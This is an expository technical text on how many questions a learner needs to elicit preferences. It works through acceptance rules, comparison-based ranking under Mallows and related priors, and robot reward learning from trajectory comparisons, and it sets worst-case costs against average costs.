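With three criteria, the lowest average is 91/20, or 4.55 queries, and the best tree again has the same maximum as Hansel's plan, six queries. The best tree reaches that maximum for two of the 20 rules, while Hansel's plan reaches it for six. Ersek Uyanık leaves open whether the tree with the lowest average under a flat prior always has the lowest maximum too.

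Under a flat prior, Huffman's tree would average 7.48 queries and never take more than eight if the assistant could ask any yes-or-no question about the 168 rules. Restricting the assistant to asking about one set at a time adds only 0.18 to the average but two to the maximum.

### Queries needed to confirm a rule

The restriction can increase the number of queries much more when the prior is concentrated. Even if the assistant is almost sure of the traveller's rule, it has to rule out the alternatives, and the number of queries this takes depends on the rule.

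A certificate, or confirming set, for a candidate is a set of queries whose answers fit that candidate and no other. The smallest certificate for an acceptance rule contains the sufficient sets that become insufficient if any criterion is removed, and the insufficient sets that become sufficient if any criterion is added. The 20 rules for three criteria have certificates of the following sizes.

| The traveller accepts | Number of such rules | Queries to confirm |
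|---|---|---|
| every trip, or no trip | 2 | 1 |
| trips that are good on one particular criterion | 3 | 2 |
| trips that are good on both of two particular criteria, or on at least one of them | 6 | 3 |
| trips that are good on all three criteria, or on at least one | 2 | 4 |
| trips that are good on one particular criterion and at least one other, or on that criterion or both others | 6 | 4 |
| trips that are good on any two of the three | 1 | 6 |

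A candidate's depth in any questioning tree is at least the size of its smallest certificate, so the prior-weighted average of these sizes is a second lower bound on the expected query complexity. Under a flat prior over the 20 rules, this bound is 3.2, which is weaker than the entropy bound of 4.32. Under a confident prior, it can be much stronger than the entropy bound.

If one rule has a probability of 0.9 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 0.89 bits, whichever rule is the likely one.

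If the likely rule is "accept every trip", the assistant should first ask about the empty set, which is a trip that is bad on every criterion. A traveller who would take that trip would take any trip, so a "yes" ends the session. If the answer is "no", 19 equally likely rules remain. Ersek Uyanık's figures imply that finding the right one takes another 85/19, or about 4.47, queries on average, so the overall average is 1 + 0.1 × 4.47, or about 1.45.

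No tree can confirm "any two of three" in fewer than six queries. If that is the likely rule, with prior probability 0.9, the average is therefore at least 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is already higher than the 4.55 for a flat prior. No tree can use fewer than 91 queries in total over the 20 rules either. The best tree for the flat prior achieves both minimums, so it is also the best tree here. Its other 19 rules average 4.47 queries, so the exact average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4.47 = 5.85. The average rises because the traveller now probably has the hardest rule.

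Two equally confident priors thus lead to averages of 1.45 and 5.85 questions. If the assistant could ask directly whether the rule was "any two of three", the second average would be 1.43. As the probability of one candidate approaches 1, the expected query complexity approaches the size of that candidate's smallest certificate, while the entropy approaches zero. The "medium" budget in the first section was a small example, with a certificate of two threshold questions.

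Choosing the tree at random doesn't help either. The rule "any two of three" takes at least six queries in every tree, so the average for the hardest rule cannot fall below six. In terms of Yao's principle, the least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to this rule.

### What the easy prior costs in the worst case

When the likely rule is "accept every trip", the best plan differs between the two measures. The query about the empty set is not in the certificate for "any two of three", so a plan that starts with that query takes at least seven queries for that rule, one more than necessary. If Ersek Uyanık's open question covered all priors, the answer would therefore be no, even for three criteria.

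The assistant can stay within six queries by asking about {price} first and asking about the empty set only after a "yes". A traveller who accepts every trip then answers two queries instead of one. The table compares these plans with the optimal tree that Ersek Uyanık gives for the flat prior. That tree takes five queries to identify "accept every trip".

| Plan | Most queries | Average if "accept every trip" has probability 0.9 | Average under a flat prior |
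|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set first | 7 | 1.45 | 5.25 |
| {price} first, then the empty set after a "yes" | 6 | 2.28 | 4.65 |
| Optimal tree for the flat prior | 6 | 4.95 | 4.55 |

The second plan has the lowest average number of queries under the confident prior of any plan with a maximum of six. Reducing the maximum from seven to six therefore raises the average by 0.83 queries if the prior is right. If all 20 rules are equally common, the second plan uses 0.6 fewer queries on average.

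### Knowing the order of importance

Another kind of prior knowledge makes the certificates themselves smaller. Suppose the assistant knows that price matters at least as much as speed, and speed at least as much as comfort. A sufficient set then stays sufficient if one of its criteria is replaced with a more important one, so each answer settles more sets. A "yes" to {speed, comfort} settles the other two pairs, and a "no" to {price} settles the other two single criteria. These two queries confirm "any two of three", which took six queries without the order. If that rule has a probability of 0.9, the certificate bound on the average number of queries falls from 5.4 to about 1.8.

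Ersek Uyanık measured the effect with her own method, which follows a path through the sets and asks about the middle set of the unsettled stretch. With three criteria and no further information, it averages 4.65 queries over the 20 rules. Knowing the full order of importance leaves ten rules and lowers the average to 3.8. If the assistant also knows that the most important criterion outweighs the other two together, nine rules remain and the average is 3.67. Her method adapts easily to this kind of information, but she knows of no equivalent of Hansel's chains for it.

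The saving depends on the order being right, because the assistant assigns zero probability to ten of the 20 rules, so it cannot identify them.

### Splitting the remaining probability evenly

Ersek Uyanık could find the best tree for 168 rules but not for 7,581. For larger problems, people usually use generalised binary search, the greedy rule from the first section, which splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible. The first query in her best tree does this exactly, with 84 rules on each side, and she found that evenly balanced queries usually did best later in the tree too. But at one point where 18 rules remain, a query that splits them into six and 12 leads to the same average as one that splits them into nine and nine.

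The greedy rule also picks a sensible first query under both confident priors. When "accept every trip" has a probability of 0.9, the greedy rule asks about the empty set, which splits the probability into 0.9 and 0.1, the most even split available. When "any two of three" is the likely rule, the greedy rule again chooses the best available query, but the answer has only about a 3 per cent chance of ruling out "any two of three", so one query is unlikely to make much progress.

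With many criteria, even counting the rules consistent with each answer to a query takes too long. Torvik and Triantaphyllou instead counted the unsettled sets that each answer would settle, and asked about the set whose two counts were closest. Ersek Uyanık reports that they tested this on every rule for up to five criteria and on samples of rules for six to 11, and found it slightly better on average than Hansel's plan. They also proved that it does not always give the lowest average. Ersek Uyanık's variant chooses the set whose less informative answer would settle the most sets. It took seven queries instead of her earlier method's 11 for one rule over four criteria, but five instead of three for "accept every trip".

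Several proofs bound how much worse a greedy plan can be than the best one. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta proved that, for classifiers that learn by requesting labels for examples, a popular greedy rule is approximately as good as any other strategy at keeping the number of labels low. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) showed that greedy plans are competitive with the best plan when a problem is adaptively submodular, meaning that the expected benefit of a query never grows as more answers come in.

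The amount of probability a query is expected to rule out has this property. If the remaining candidates that imply a "yes" have total probability a and those that imply a "no" have total probability b, the expected amount is 2ab/(a + b). Further answers can only reduce a and b, and the expected amount falls when either does. With three criteria and a flat prior, asking about {price} rules out 42 per cent of the probability on average if it is the first query. If the traveller has already answered "no" to {speed, comfort}, it rules out only 8 per cent of the original total.

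Diminishing returns limit how many queries the greedy rule needs, by roughly the following argument. Suppose the best plan can rule out every wrong candidate in k queries. At each step, some available query must then rule out at least 1/k of the total probability of the remaining wrong candidates, since otherwise k queries could not remove it all. The greedy rule does at least this well, so after about k × ln(1/p) queries that total is below p, the probability of the least likely candidate, and no wrong candidate can be left.

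The guarantee weakens as p falls. *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (Cicalese, Laber and Saettler, 2013) reports guarantees of this type for the expected cost, with a factor that grows with log(1/p). log2(1/p) is 4.3 under the flat prior over 20 rules and 7.6 under either confident prior, where each unlikely rule has probability 1/190. Later methods replaced log(1/p) with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which does not depend on the prior.

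A greedy rule for the worst case can ignore the prior. Saettler, Laber and Cicalese (2014), in *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems*, count the pairs of candidates that the learner has yet to tell apart. They assume each query gets its less favourable answer and choose the query that separates the most pairs per unit cost. When every query has two possible answers, the worst-case cost of the resulting tree is at most 2 × ln N times the best possible for N candidates.

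These guarantees are too loose to be useful for four criteria. For 168 rules, the factor 2 × ln N is about ten, which would allow 100 queries when only 16 exist. However, Cicalese and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log N, for either the expected or the worst-case number of queries, unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems now considered intractable have fast solutions. These proofs concern the hardest query lists. For acceptance rules, Hansel's plan achieves the lowest possible worst case, and with four criteria its average is within a quarter of a query of the optimum.

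### One tree for both measures

Cicalese and colleagues also showed that a single tree can come within a factor proportional to log N of both the best expected cost and the best worst-case cost. Their algorithm first builds a main path of queries by assuming that each answer leaves the most pairs to separate. It then builds smaller trees in the same way for the candidates that branch off the path at each query. Since no efficient algorithm can do better than log N on either measure alone, aiming for both adds at most a constant factor to the guarantee. They see a need for such trees when the prior is only a rough estimate or a long session would be dangerous, as when doctors have to choose an antidote for a poisoned patient.

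Saettler and colleagues asked how close one tree can come to both optima if computing time does not matter. Their method combines two existing trees, one with a low expected cost E and one with a low worst-case cost W:

1. Choose a positive number ρ.
2. Follow the first tree until its next query would bring the total cost to ρW or more.
3. Switch to the second tree, leaving out the candidates that earlier answers have eliminated.

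The worst-case cost is at most (1 + ρ)W, since the learner incurs less than ρW before switching and at most W afterwards. The expected cost is at most (1 + 1/ρ)E. A candidate that reaches the switch would have cost at least ρW in the first tree, so adding at most W multiplies its cost by at most 1 + 1/ρ. Candidates identified before the switch have the same cost as in the first tree.

If all queries cost the same, a closer analysis improves the limit on the expected cost to (1 + 2/(ρ² + 2ρ))E.

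| ρ | Limit on the worst case | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 W | 2.6 E |
| 1 | 2 W | 1.67 E |
| 2 | 3 W | 1.25 E |

Actual results can be far better than these limits. In the previous section's example of 1,000 candidates with halving probabilities, Huffman's tree averages just under two queries but can take 999, and the balanced tree takes ten. With ρ = 1, the learner asks nine queries from Huffman's tree and then switches to the balanced tree, so the worst case falls to 19 queries. Only one user in 512 reaches the switch, so the average rises by less than 0.02, although the guarantee allows an average of up to 3.3.

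A stronger guarantee holds when the learner may ask any yes-or-no question. Saettler and colleagues cite a result by Milidiú and Laber for trees whose worst case may exceed the smallest possible maximum by up to c queries. The best such tree has an average within 1/1.618^(c − 1) queries of the Huffman tree's, which is optimal, so allowing two extra queries in the worst case brings the average within 0.62 of a query of the optimum. When the learner must choose from a restricted list of questions, the method of Saettler and colleagues limits the increase in the average only to a multiple of E, which can be large if the likely candidates are hard to confirm.

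## Ranking ten alternatives by pairwise comparison

Suppose the travel assistant has to learn how its user ranks ten destinations, and in each query it asks which of two destinations the user prefers. Ten destinations have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Since log2(10!) is about 21.8, every plan needs at least 22 comparisons for some user. Merge insertion, a sorting method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, never needs more than 22, so the worst-case query complexity is 22. For m alternatives, the lower bound log2(m!) grows in proportion to m log m. A hundred alternatives need at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

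Every ranking of ten alternatives takes exactly nine queries to confirm, whereas some acceptance rules took more than others. The smallest certificate consists of the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. If the assistant skips one of these, the user could still prefer those two alternatives in the opposite order. A confident prior over rankings therefore cannot favour a candidate that is unusually hard to confirm, as happened with "any two of three". But the average number of queries cannot fall below nine either, unless the prior rules out some rankings altogether.

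Binary insertion is a simple way to sort. The assistant keeps a ranked list, starting with one destination, and places each new destination by repeatedly halving the range of positions where it could go. For ten destinations this takes at most 25 comparisons, and 22.2 on average if all orders are equally likely.

### Insertion under a Mallows prior

In *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, Peters and Procaccia (2021) ask how many fewer comparisons a learner needs if it has a prior over rankings. Their main example is the Mallows model, which has a reference ranking and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^D, where D is the number of pairs it orders differently from the reference. All rankings are equally likely when φ = 1, while each further disagreement halves the probability when φ = 0.5. At this value, the reference ranking of ten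 destinations has a probability of only about 0.3 per cent, but a typical user disagrees with it on just seven of the 45 pairs.

Under this model, if the assistant inserts destinations in the reference order, each new one goes to the bottom of the list with probability proportional to 1, one place higher with probability proportional to φ, two places higher with φ², and so on. These probabilities do not depend on how the user ordered the earlier destinations. The assistant can therefore lay the possible places along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and search by halving the line instead of the list.

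With φ = 0.5, halving the line means starting at the bottom and moving up one place at a time. For example, the fourth destination goes to the bottom with probability 8/15, which takes one comparison, and to the next place up with probability 4/15, which takes two. The other two places take three comparisons each, so the average is 25/15, or about 1.67 comparisons.

However long the list, a new destination passes fewer than one of the others on average, so each insertion averages fewer than two comparisons. The average for ten destinations is 15.7, close to the entropy of 15.5 bits. For 100 destinations it is about 196, compared with at least 525 in the worst case for any method. This is why the average grows only in proportion to m, written O(m), for any fixed φ below 1. The rate depends on φ. Peters and Procaccia show that the entropy per alternative is at most

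(φ × log2(1/φ) + (1 − φ) × log2(1/(1 − φ))) / (1 − φ),

which is 2 bits for φ = 0.5 and 4.7 for φ = 0.9, and grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

The halving search comes from *A note on average-case sorting* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2013), which proves that it works for any prior over rankings. In the version of the result that Peters and Procaccia state, the search averages at most H + 2(m − 1) comparisons, where H is the entropy of the prior. No method can average fewer than H comparisons, or fewer than m − 1 if every ranking is possible, so this bound is within a constant factor of the optimum. For ten alternatives, however, the bound is too loose to be useful, because with φ = 0.5 it allows 33.5 comparisons, more than binary insertion ever needs without a prior.

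### Users who disagree with the reference ranking

If the assistant inserts each destination by comparing upward one place at a time, a user with the reference ranking answers nine comparisons. Each pair that a user orders differently adds one comparison, but each inserted destination that reaches the top saves one. A user with the reverse order disagrees on all 45 pairs and sends all nine inserted destinations to the top, for a total of 9 + 45 − 9 = 45. Moran and Yehudayoff show that, for any prior, a ranking with probability p takes at most log2(1/p) + 2m comparisons.

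The Mallows model gives the reverse order a probability of about one in 10^16, so the number of comparisons that order requires has almost no effect on the average. Real populations may well contain a minority with opposite tastes. If 90 per cent of users follow the model and the other 10 per cent follow the same model centred on the reverse order, the majority average 15.7 comparisons and the minority 41.9, for an overall average of 18.3. The prior still appears to save comparisons overall, although one user in ten answers nearly twice as many as ordinary sorting would require.

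The assistant can reduce the number of comparisons by checking only the lowest one or two positions for each new destination, then using binary search on the rest of the list if the destination ranks higher.

| Method | Reference order | Average, Mallows with φ = 0.5 | Average, all orders equally likely | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place at a time | 9 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 45 |
| Two places, then halving | 9 | 16.3 | 26.7 | 34 |
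| One place, then halving | 9 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 30 |
| Halving throughout | 19 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 25 |

The reverse order is the worst case for all four methods. Checking two places first removes 11 comparisons from the worst case and adds only 0.6 to the average if the model is right. The fallback has to happen within each insertion, because an assistant that gave up after 22 comparisons and started merge insertion from scratch could still ask 44 in total.

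On longer lists, a binary search over everything beyond the first place or two wastes comparisons, because most items still belong close to their predicted places. The learner can instead check places at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the prediction until it has gone too far, then run a binary search within the last gap. *Generalized Sorting with Predictions* (2020) notes that this kind of search takes a number of comparisons proportional to log w when the prediction is off by w places, so even with a very bad prediction it needs no more comparisons than ordinary binary search, up to a constant factor.

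Bai and Coester (2023), in *Sorting with Predictions*, extend this to whole rankings without a probability model. Their learner starts with a predicted position for each item. If item i is η_i places from its predicted position, the number of comparisons is proportional to the sum of log(η_i + 2). This rises smoothly from order m when the predictions are accurate to order m log m when they are useless. They prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

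They also consider a learner with a source of comparisons that is easy to consult but unreliable, which for the travel assistant might be a recommender's guesses about its user. The learner uses the guesses to find a place for each new item, asks the user enough questions to check that place, and searches again from the last point on its search path that is consistent with the user's answers. The number of questions to the user depends on how many guesses about each item were wrong. With several sources of guesses, the learner does about as well as if it had known from the start which source was best.

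### Mixtures and Plackett–Luce models

A better prior can also help the minority. A mixture of k Mallows models gives each type of user a separate reference ranking. Peters and Procaccia prove that the entropy of the mixture is at most log2 k + O(m), because identifying a user's type takes at most log2 k bits. Even 2^m types therefore add at most m bits. In the example with a 10 per cent minority, knowing the two types and their shares brings the entropy to at most 15.9 bits, compared with the 18.3 comparisons that the assistant averages if it ignores the minority.

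In a mixture, the insertion probabilities depend on the order so far, and computing them exactly is intractable in general. Peters and Procaccia propose estimating them by sampling rankings that fit the user's answers. A cruder alternative is to run a separate search for each type in parallel, but this can multiply the number of comparisons by k.

The Plackett–Luce model gives each alternative a positive weight and builds a ranking from the top. It draws the first alternative with probability proportional to its weight, then draws each later one in the same way from those that remain. For two alternatives, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each alternative's weight as its reward.

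How much this prior saves depends on how unequal the weights are. With weights 1, 2, 3, ..., m, the entropy still grows in proportion to m log m, as it does for a flat prior. With ten alternatives, the heaviest beats the second heaviest only 53 per cent of the time, which leaves much of the order uncertain. If each weight is half the next one up, an alternative beats the one just below it 67 per cent of the time and the one five places below it 97 per cent of the time. Peters and Procaccia prove that the entropy is O(m) for any constant ratio of one half or less between neighbouring weights, and conjecture the same for every ratio below 1.

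### Savings on recorded votes

Peters and Procaccia tested their method on 68 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and on one set of joke ratings. They put the voters in random order and simulated each voter's answers from their recorded ranking. The learner used a flat prior for the first ten voters. Before each later voter, it refitted its model to all the rankings collected so far. The table gives the average number of comparisons per voter for five of the sets.

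| Data | Alternatives | Flat prior | Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington election, 2009 | 6 | 10.52 | 7.53 | 7.90 |
| Debian election, 2006 | 8 | 16.38 | 12.34 | 13.09 |
| Sushi preferences | 10 | 23.41 | 20.96 | 21.05 |
| Dublin North election | 12 | 30.98 | 27.99 | 28.38 |
| Jester jokes | 19 | 59.47 | 55.03 | 54.55 |

The average saving over all the sets was 10.1 per cent. This may overstate the benefit of the prior, because the baseline was slightly inefficient. For ten alternatives it took 23.4 comparisons, while well-balanced binary insertion averages 22.2 over all orders. Against that average, the Mallows saving on the sushi data would be nearer 6 per cent than 10. The Plackett–Luce figures are also less certain, because the model was slow to fit and was tested on only the first 250 voters in one random order.

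The learned prior made the number of comparisons vary more between voters. The standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 1.97 on the sushi data and from 0.48 to 3.31 on the Debian data. Peters and Procaccia attribute this to voters whose preferences are far from the reference ranking.

A simulation also cannot show how people react to the questions. The learner inserts alternatives in their predicted order, so a voter could guess that order from the questions and go along with it to save effort. Peters and Procaccia suggest a laboratory study of this effect.

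### Ruling rankings out

A Mallows prior makes some rankings of m alternatives very unlikely but none impossible, so it cannot lower the worst case. Moran and Yehudayoff point out that even if a prior has an entropy of only two bits, a learner that must never err still needs at least log2(m!) comparisons for some user, as long as the prior gives every ranking some probability. A structural restriction lowers the worst case because it rules out some rankings. In 1976 Michael Fredman proved that if only M rankings are possible, log2 M + 2m comparisons are always enough.

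With a wrong Mallows prior, the learner only needs to ask more questions. But if a restriction excludes the user's true ranking, or a prior gives it zero probability, the learner can end up with a ranking the user does not hold.

*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) studies single-peaked preferences, a well-known restriction from political science. Suppose the ten alternatives are hotels along a coast road. A user's preferences are single-peaked if the user has a favourite hotel, the peak, and prefers the closer of any two hotels on the same side of it. The restriction does not determine how the user compares hotels on opposite sides. It leaves 2^(m−1) possible rankings of m alternatives, or 512 for ten hotels, so finding a user's ranking takes at least nine comparisons in the worst case.

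If the assistant knows the order of the hotels along the road, Conitzer's method first finds the peak. It compares two neighbouring hotels near the middle, and the preferred one shows which side the peak is on. Repeated halving finds the peak among ten hotels in at most four comparisons. Each later place in the ranking goes to the nearest unranked hotel on one side of the peak or the other, and filling these places takes at most eight more comparisons. The total is at most 12, or m − 2 + log2 m for m hotels, with the logarithm rounded up.

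The assistant can do better by first comparing the hotels at the two ends of the road, since one of them must be the user's least favourite. It removes the hotel the user likes less and repeats, which takes exactly nine comparisons for every user. Nine is therefore the worst case, and it is also the lowest possible average under a flat prior over the 512 rankings. If the aim is only to choose a hotel for a group, it is quicker to find each user's peak, which takes at most four comparisons. With an odd number of users, the median of these peaks beats every other hotel in a majority vote.

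A prior can save more comparisons under the restriction, because some rankings then take fewer than nine to confirm. If a user prefers the northernmost hotel to its neighbour, the peak must be the northernmost hotel, and the rest of the ranking follows. If the prior gives this ranking almost all the probability, an assistant can average little more than one comparison.

The saving is much smaller if the assistant does not know the order of the hotels. The first user could then have any ranking, so the assistant has to find it by ordinary sorting. For later users, Conitzer's method compares their preferences with one ranking it already has. It finds the new user's peak and then the hotels between the two users' peaks, which are those that each user prefers to the other's peak. The two users must rank these hotels in opposite orders. The method then inserts the remaining hotels into the new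 user's ranking one by one.

This takes at most 4m − 6 comparisons, which is 34 for ten hotels, more than sorting needs. The bound is below log2 m! only with 36 or more alternatives. In Conitzer's simulations the average was roughly 3m. He drew each voter's peak at random, then chose each next alternative by a coin toss between the nearest on either side until one side ran out. This method does not make all single-peaked rankings equally likely. With ten hotels, the ranking that starts at the northern end has a probability of one in ten instead of one in 512.

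### Alternatives as points on a map

Knowing the hotels' exact positions helps more than knowing only their order, provided that users rank hotels by distance from some preferred spot on the road. Comparing two hotels then shows which side of their midpoint the user's spot is on. Ten hotels have 45 midpoints, which divide the road into 46 stretches, each with its own ranking. A binary search over the midpoints finds the right stretch in at most six comparisons. Conitzer's general bound for m alternatives is 2⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons, or eight for ten hotels.

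Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider the same problem in d dimensions. The alternatives are points at known positions, and the user ranks them by distance from an unknown point. In a plane, each comparison shows which side of a line the user's point is on. The lines for all pairs divide the plane into regions, one for each possible ranking. If Q(n, d) is the number of regions for n points, then

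Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1), with Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1.

For ten points this gives 46 rankings in one dimension, 916 in two and 10,366 in three. The number grows roughly as n^(2d), so the information bound on the number of comparisons is about 2d × log2 n.

To rank n points in d dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the points in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already determine its result. If every possible ranking is equally likely, the method needs at most a constant times d log n comparisons on average. In simulations with 100 random points in up to 100 dimensions, the number of comparisons never exceeded twice the information-theoretic lower bound.

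In two or more dimensions, the worst case takes at least n − 1 comparisons. Some arrangements of the points produce a region with n − 1 sides, and the learner has to ask about every side to confirm that a user's point lies in it. With 1,000 points in a plane, that is at least 999 comparisons, while the information bound is about 37.

The average is therefore low only if few users have such rankings. Jamieson and Nowak show that if no ranking is more than c times as likely as under a flat prior, the average is at most c times the flat-prior average. For a concentrated prior, c can be so large that this bound is useless. If the many-sided region has a probability of 0.9, the average for 1,000 points is at least 899 comparisons.

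The restriction saves few comparisons unless the learner also chooses them based on earlier answers. For ten points in a plane, a random selection must include at least 32 of the 45 possible comparisons to have an even chance of determining the ranking.

| What the learner knows about ten alternatives | Most comparisons | Average | Assumption behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (binary insertion) | 25 | 22.2 | All orders equally likely |
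| A Mallows prior with φ = 0.5 (one place at a time) | 45 | 15.7 | Users follow the model |
| One other user's ranking, both single-peaked | 34 | About 30 | Random peak, then coin tosses |
| Their order along a line | 9 | 9 | None |
| Their positions on a line | 6 | 5.6 | All 46 rankings equally likely |
| Their positions in a plane | At least 10 | At least 9.8 | All 916 rankings equally likely |

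### When the restriction is wrong

Small departures from a restriction can cause large errors. Conitzer gives the example of a left-wing voter who ranks eight candidates from left to right, except that she moves the fifth candidate, a friend, above the fourth. His method starts by comparing those two, so it places her peak on the right. It returns the first five candidates almost in reverse, with nine of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. Working from the outside in would get only one pair wrong here, since it never compares the fourth candidate with the fifth.

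Conitzer's remedy is to check the result by asking about each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and to fall back on ordinary sorting if any answer contradicts it. For ten alternatives in a known order, the outside-in method and the check take at most 18 comparisons in total, and a failed check leads to at most 22 more. If fewer than about 18 per cent of users have preferences that break the restriction, the average stays below 22 comparisons, but a user who breaks it may have to answer as many as 40. The check also removes most of the advantage of knowing exact positions, because it takes m − 1 comparisons however quickly the learner found the ranking.

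Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version of their method on 100 sounds, using similarity ratings from people. For each sound, the task was to rank the others by similarity to it. They expected errors to persist if the learner repeated a question, so their method settles a doubtful pair by comparing both sounds with several others and taking a vote. With the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map, the method used 14.5 per cent of the possible comparisons and disagreed with people's ratings on 31 per cent of pairs. The map disagreed with the ratings on 23 per cent, so most of the error came from relying on the map and would have remained even if the learner had asked about every pair.

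## A robot's reward function learned from trajectory comparisons

Jamieson and Nowak's method relied on knowing where the alternatives lay on a map. Robotics researchers make a similar assumption when a robot has to learn how someone wants it to move. They describe each trajectory, meaning one complete movement, by a few features, such as its distance from a person or the tilt of the cup the robot is carrying. The reward of a trajectory A is a weighted sum of its features,

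r(A) = w1 × f1(A) + w2 × f2(A) + ... + wd × fd(A).

The robot can measure the features f1 to fd but does not know the person's weights, w1 to wd. In each query it shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses comparisons because people cannot reliably score a robot's movements, and even experts have trouble demonstrating what they want on a robot with many joints.

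### How each comparison divides the weights

A person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B if the weighted sum of the differences between their features, A's minus B's, is positive. If each possible set of weights is a point in space, the points where the sum is zero form a line for two features and a plane for three. The person's answer rules out every point on one side of this boundary. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference, so error-free answers can reveal only the direction of the weights, not their size.

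Suppose a robot carries a mug across a desk, and the only features are its distance from a laptop and its distance from a person. If both reward weights are positive, their direction is an angle between 0 degrees, where only the laptop matters, and 90 degrees, where only the person does. Suppose trajectory A passes 10 cm further from the laptop than B, and B passes 10 cm further from the person than A. Someone who prefers B has an angle above 45 degrees. If B passes 20 cm further from the person instead, the dividing angle falls to about 27 degrees. The robot can test any angle in the range by choosing the distances.

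Finding the angle to within one degree means choosing among 90 intervals. Under a flat prior, the entropy is log2 90, or 6.5 bits, and repeated halving takes six or seven queries. Now suppose that the angle has a 90 per cent chance of lying in a nine-degree band in the middle, with the probability spread evenly inside the band and evenly outside it. The entropy has three parts:

- 0.47 bits for whether the angle is in the band;
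- 0.9 × log2 9 = 2.85 bits for its position inside the band;
- 0.1 × log2 81 = 0.63 bits for its position outside.

The total is about 4.0 bits. The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Most queries | Average if the prior is right | Average if all angles are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 7 | 6.06 | 6.58 |
| Search the band, testing its edges in the fourth query | 10 | 4.04 | 8.82 |
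| Ask about the middle of the band, then about an edge | 8 | 4.54 | 7.10 |

Searching the band closely saves two queries on average, but people outside it answer nine or ten queries. Using the second query to check an edge of the band reduces the average saving to one and a half queries and the maximum number of queries to eight. Each additional feature adds another unknown angle, which takes roughly six or seven more queries at this precision.

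### Comparisons from a fixed pool

A robot cannot always perform the trajectories that a comparison requires, because its joints and the obstacles around it limit where it can move. Many methods therefore generate a pool of trajectories in advance and choose comparisons from it. The worst-case number of queries then depends on the pool.

A pool of comparisons can be very bad even with only three features. Suppose the robot knows that the third weight is 1. The other two weights then place each possible reward function at a point on a plane, and each comparison corresponds to a line across that plane. Suppose also that the pool contains 1,000 comparisons whose lines are tangent to the same circle at evenly spaced points. An answer is "no" if the person's weights lie on the same side of the line as the circle, and "yes" if they lie on the other side.

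Someone whose weights are at the centre of the circle answers "no" to every comparison. Weights just outside the circle, next to the point where a line touches it, give a "yes" to that line's comparison alone. To predict all 1,000 answers, the robot has to tell these 1,001 candidates apart, and each query tests only one of them, so the worst case is 1,000 queries. If the robot could design its own comparisons, it could draw lines through the circle that halve the candidates each time, and it would need only ten queries.

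A concentrated prior may or may not help, as with the acceptance rules over four criteria. If one outer candidate has probability 0.9 and the other 1,000 candidates share the rest equally, the average is about 51 queries. If the centre has probability 0.9, the average is about 950, because confirming the centre takes every query in the pool.

The robot needs far fewer queries for people whose weights lie further from the circle, because they answer "yes" to a run of neighbouring comparisons. If the run contains 100 comparisons, the robot can find a "yes" in at most 16 queries by asking at closer and closer spacings, and then find each end of the run by binary search, using fewer than 30 queries in total. With the same pool, the number of queries therefore ranges from under 30 to 1,000, depending on the person.

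Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* analyses this dependence for classifiers in general. Learning a linear reward function is a special case, in which the feature differences of each comparison are the example and the answer is its label. His measure of difficulty, the splitting index, depends on the available examples, the true classifier and the accuracy required. It is roughly the share of pairs of clearly different candidate classifiers that a good query can separate whichever answer comes back. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy when this share is large, but in inverse proportion to the share when it is small.

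Supervised learning in which the learner does not choose its examples needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε. *Splitting Index* (Zhang, 2017) uses a threshold on a line as an example where choosing works well, and the mug-carrying robot's single angle is a problem of this kind. In the circular pool, choosing does not help with someone at the centre. To be certain of predicting 99 per cent of that person's answers, the robot has to ask about every tenth comparison, which takes 100 queries, or 1/ε.

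The robot could have guessed the centre at the start and been right, but it could not have verified the guess. According to *The true sample complexity of active learning*, bounds of this kind need careful interpretation, because active learning helps in the limit in many problems where researchers had believed it did not, often exponentially. In the circular pool, for instance, the first "yes" may be hard to find, but after that each doubling of the accuracy takes only a query or two.

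With a prior, the robot can calculate when it is confident enough to stop. If the centre has a prior probability of 0.9, its probability reaches 0.95 after 527 answers of "no", and a robot that needs no more confidence than that can skip the other 473 queries. If the person's weights are next to one of the skipped comparisons, the robot will predict one answer in 1,000 wrongly. Without a prior, it cannot calculate how likely the remaining candidates are.

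### Volume removal

The best plan is again too hard to compute, so in practice robots choose one query at a time. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule called volume removal. The robot samples many possible weights from its current prior, then looks for the pair of trajectories for which the less helpful answer would remove the most probability from the sample. If people never make mistakes, this rule greedily splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible.

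Bıyık and Sadigh report that the rule is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive plan if it uses ln(1/ε) times as many queries. For example, removing 95 per cent as much volume takes up to three times as many queries. The guarantee does not cover how soon the robot behaves well.

In five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh's method took between 79 and 189 seconds to choose one query. They cut this to about four to six seconds per query by choosing ten at a time from a pool of 500,000. Batches are less adaptive, so they can require more queries. On the simplest task, where they could compare the methods most directly, choosing one at a time required the fewest queries.

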